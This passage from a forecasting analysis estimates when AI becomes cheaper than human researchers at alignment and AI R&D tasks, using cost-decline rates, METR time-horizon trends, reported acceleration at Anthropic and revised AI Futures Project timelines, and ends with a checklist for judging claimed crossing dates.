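- The standard deviation is 0.71 × √3.92 = 1.41.
- The lead is 0.92 / 1.41 = 0.65 standard deviations above zero, and 74% of a bell curve lies below that point.

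The table repeats this for the other years, for the higher volatility, and for a cost that falls only threefold a year. For the threefold fall, the curve gives a volatility of 0.54.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fivefold yearly fall:** AI's expected lead in log cost | −0.69 | 0.92 | 2.53 |
| Standard deviation, volatility 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 1.93 |
| Chance that AI is cheaper | 18% | 74% | 90% |
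| Standard deviation, volatility 1.24 | 1.34 | 2.45 | 3.36 |
| Chance that AI is cheaper | 30% | 65% | 77% |
| **Threefold yearly fall:** AI's expected lead in log cost | −1.20 | −0.11 | 0.99 |
| Standard deviation, volatility 0.54 | 0.58 | 1.07 | 1.47 |
| Chance that AI is cheaper | 2% | 46% | 75% |

Higher volatility makes large departures from the expected cost trend more likely in both directions. It therefore raises the chance that AI becomes cheaper than human researchers early, but lowers the chance that this happens by the third year, which is after the median date.

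Five yearly changes is more data than AI has. With only two changes, the chances at a volatility of 0.71 become 19%, 72% and 87%. If the forecaster estimated the volatility from the five changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula would use a distribution with fatter tails, and the chances would be 21%, 73% and 87%. Both corrections affect the chances less than switching between the two volatilities does.

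### How much the price series moves the median

If AI costs fall threefold a year, the median crossing comes after 2.1 years, in January 2029, eight months later than if they fall fivefold a year. Published rates span a much wider range. The same task crosses in about 11 months at Epoch AI's rate of 13-fold a year, and in four and a half years at Zhu's rate of 40% a year.

A single method can give very different dates. Erol and colleagues, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold a year on another. This cost is close to the cost of an accepted result. The first rate gives a crossing in about nine months and the second in about two years.

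Tadepalli found a similar pattern when simulating whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more compute or staff. Knowing how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while knowing how fast time horizons grow would remove almost none. Better data on the rate of decline would probably also improve a crossing forecast more than a better model of the noise would.

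### When checking costs more than doing the work

Suppose instead that $7,500 of the $60,000 pays for 50 hours of review and the remaining $52,500 pays for inference and experiments. The human cost is still $6,000, including a colleague's check, and the agent always succeeds.

If only the AI part falls fivefold a year, the total is $18,000 after one year, $9,600 after two and $7,920 after three. It never falls below the remaining $7,500 in other costs, which is 1.25 times the human cost. A forecaster who applied the fivefold rate to the whole $60,000 would still predict that AI becomes cheaper in May 2028.

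If review time also fell by 10% a year, the costs would meet after about 2.9 years. If the agent succeeded only four times in five and a person redid the failures, they would meet after about 4.3 years.

Some evidence suggests that AI is even further from becoming cheaper than human researchers at designing evaluations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. If a design must be useful to be accepted, these results give no finite AI cost per accepted design. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which resembles judging conceptual research.

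### When AI already costs 3% as much

For software tasks that a model can barely do, inference costs around 3% as much as having a human do them. The date when AI becomes cheaper than a human therefore depends on when a model can do the task.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. If horizons have doubled every 131 days since then, the best model's horizon is now about 30 hours (est.). Reaching a month of human work, or 173 hours, would take another log₂(173 / 30) = 2.53 doublings. At 131 days each, that is about 11 months, which puts the date in November 2027. At 196 days each, METR's average for 2019 to 2025, the date is April 2028.

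A mistake in the starting horizon is easy to correct for, because doubling the horizon brings the date forward by one doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would shift the date by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring the date forward by seven to ten weeks at the faster rate.

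The rate may not hold for longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If some of the growth since 2023 came from that easier range, 131 days is too short a doubling time for month-long tasks.

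A horizon of a month is also not the same as a cost crossing, since it means only that the agent succeeds half the time. The success rate needed to break even depends on review. With a constant failure rate and a 131-day doubling time:

| Cost of review, as a share of the human cost | Success rate needed | Horizon needed | Cost crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 59 hours | April 2027 |
| 47% | 50% | 173 hours | November 2027 |
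| 75% | 78% | 483 hours | May 2028 |

Review therefore moves the date by 13 months, more than twice as much as the choice between METR's two doubling times.

### Evidence that the trend has sped up

All of these dates assume that progress continues at a steady rate. In November 2026 METR reported that progress at Anthropic may no longer be steady. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

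The result depends on choices made in the analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders can't tell which figure is best because Anthropic's redactions hide much of METR's evidence.

Mixing companies can also make a trend appear to change speed, as *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up only because Anthropic became a larger part of it. A price series that moves from one developer's models to another's could speed up for the same reason.

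METR measured ability on well-specified tasks, and prices may not have fallen as ability improved. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a given capability between January and July 2026, which overlaps with the period of faster progress. METR's finding therefore applies most directly to the month-long task, because its estimated date depends on ability rather than price.

### What a doubled rate does to the dates

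If the horizon now doubles every 66 days, it reaches a month in May 2027, about five months sooner than if it doubles every 131 days. This assumes that horizon growth speeds up as much as the index's growth did.

If the logarithm of the tenfold task's cost also fell twice as fast, the cost would fall 25-fold a year. The median crossing would move from May 2028 to August 2027, and the chance that AI is cheaper after one year would rise from 18% to 76%. With METR's other figures, the crossing would be about 16 months away for a speed-up of 1.1 and about six months away for a speed-up of 2.9. Doubling the rate would not make AI cheaper on the task for which review costs more than the human, unless review also got faster.

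If four yearly changes are fivefold and the last is 25-fold, a fit to all five averages about sevenfold a year, which brings the median forward by only three months. A forecaster who used the last year alone would bring it forward by almost nine months. The longer record is the better guide unless the fast year reflects a real change in the trend.

The chance of a year at double the expected rate depends on the volatility. At 0.71, it is about one in 55, so such a year would be a good reason to doubt the steady trend. At 1.24, it is about one in nine.

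How long the speed-up lasts matters most for tasks where AI is still much more expensive than a person. If AI costs 100 times as much, the costs become equal in about 34 months at the steady rate and 17 months at the doubled rate. If the doubled rate lasts a year and then returns to the steady rate, they become equal in about 22 months.

Whether the current acceleration lasts depends on its cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. If the estimate is right, the rate of progress could rise further, since better models would speed up the research that improves them.

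Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disagrees. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would give them more compute for experiments. In one model, doubling the expected amount of experiment compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts informal polls in which Anthropic staff said AI let them work up to 12 times as fast. Researchers at OpenAI said how much compute or staff they would give up to keep their best models, and their answers imply a gain of only about 1.3 times.

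Tadepalli has no data on Anthropic's experiment compute, so this is a plausible alternative rather than a refutation. The difference matters to alignment teams because faster progress that depends on extra experiment compute would help least with tasks whose main cost is already GPUs.

### How published forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes the best-documented series of dates for automated AI research. Its "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up. Its "superhuman AI researcher" is, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Neither milestone marks when AI becomes cheaper than human researchers, which would probably happen earlier for many separate tasks.

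The forecasts have moved in both directions:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- About three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident.
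- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Until then, even the member with the earliest dates had given it only a 50% chance before 2029.

METR's report was the largest reason for the last change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. This suggests that the model's error band was too narrow, although one surprise can't prove it.

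The new dates also depend on the method. Extrapolating staff members' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, while extrapolating the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks gives late 2027. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up, gives a median of February 2027. These dates span about 16 months, even though most of the methods rely on evidence from the same company.

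A comparison with the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, is another sign of how uncertain the speed of progress is. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. By November, however, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because the first covers a range of quantitative predictions and the second covers only AI's effect on research.

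Other forecasters revised their views too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. None of these forecasts includes the cost of an accepted piece of alignment research.

### All the variants together

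The last row applies Peterka's formula to the tenfold task. It assumes that agents do 5% of the work at the crossing and that adding capacity for one more result a year costs half what a person charges for that result. Agents then do half of the work about two years after the crossing.

| Variant | What the date marks | Median | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost falls fivefold a year, volatility 0.71 | Equal cost | May 2028 | Within a year to November 2029 |
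| The same, volatility 1.24 | Equal cost | May 2028 | Within a year to January 2033 |
| Cost falls threefold a year, volatility 0.54 | Equal cost | January 2029 | March 2028 to April 2031 |
| Cost falls 25-fold a year (doubled rate), volatility 1.18 | Equal cost | August 2027 | Within a year to May 2028 |
| Review costs 1.25 times as much as the human | Equal cost | None | None, unless review gets cheaper |
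| Horizon doubles every 131 days | Half of month-long tasks succeed | November 2027 | April 2027 to July 2028 |
| Horizon doubles every 196 days | Half of month-long tasks succeed | April 2028 | July 2027 to March 2029 |
| Horizon doubles every 66 days (doubled rate) | Half of month-long tasks succeed | May 2027 | February to October 2027 |
| Cost falls fivefold a year, then Peterka's formula | Agents do half of the work | June 2030 | Late 2029 to December 2031 |

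For equal cost, the band runs from the date at which AI has a 10% chance of being cheaper to the date at which it has a 90% chance. The error formula works in whole years, so it can only give the early end as "within a year". For the horizon, the band combines the ends of the 95% interval for the doubling time with a starting horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. At the doubled rate, that interval is half as long. The last band adds the delay of about two years to the crossing band, so it leaves out uncertainty about the delay.

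The first two rows have the same median and differ because of noise, with the higher volatility pushing the late end back by more than three years. The eight months between the fivefold and threefold medians come from the choice of series, and that gap would be more than three years with Zhu's rate. The two years between equal cost and half of the work come from the choice of model. More data on the same series would narrow the difference due to noise, but not the difference due to the choice of model.

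### Why the bands are not comparable

The same uncertainty can look very different as an error band on cost, date or share. In the fivefold case with a volatility of 0.71, the central forecast is that AI will cost 0.4 times as much as a person after two years. The 80% band runs from 0.07 to 2.4 times, a factor of six either way.

The faster costs fall, the fewer years that factor represents. Costs that fall fivefold a year drop by a factor of six in 1.1 years, while costs that fall 40% a year take 3.5 years. A series can therefore have a wide error band on cost and a fairly narrow one on date, or the reverse. The band on date may also have no upper limit if there is a real chance that AI and human costs never meet.

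A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so its error band is narrow at both ends of the curve and wide in the middle, even if the forecaster is equally uncertain throughout. For example, if the estimated odds could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the band is 5% to 18% for a forecast share of 10%, 33% to 67% for a share of 50%, and 90% to 97% for a share of 95%.

The bands also account for different sources of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's band includes future shocks and error in the trend. The horizon band includes measurement error but no future shocks, which is one reason it looks so precise. Converting two forecasts into the chance that the same event will have happened by the same date allows a fair comparison.

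### A checklist for judging a claimed crossing date

1. **Which task is it for?** A date for "alignment research" as a whole averages over tasks that have already crossed and tasks that may never cross. Ask what a reviewer would have to accept.
2. **What does the date mark?** It could be when AI can do the task, when it costs less, when it does half of the work, or when a company would prefer it to its staff.
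3. **What do the costs include?** Both sides should include failed attempts, experiment compute and review.
4. **What would happen if inference were free?** If AI would still cost more, a trend in AI prices can't give a crossing date.
5. **Where does the rate of change come from?** Check how many years of data it uses and how similar the tasks are. Then recalculate the date with the slowest published rate that seems reasonable.
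6. **How likely is the outcome to fall inside the band?** The forecaster should state a probability and say whether the band allows for error in the trend as well as noise around it.
7. **What if progress speeds up or slows down?** Double the rate and halve it. If the decision changes, the forecaster needs to explain why one speed is more likely.
8. **How far has the same forecaster's date moved in the past year?** If it has moved by more than the width of the band, the band is probably too narrow.
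9. **What result would show that the forecast is wrong, and by when?** A forecaster who wrote down the task, the standard for acceptance and the reviewing time in advance can't redefine them later to save the date.
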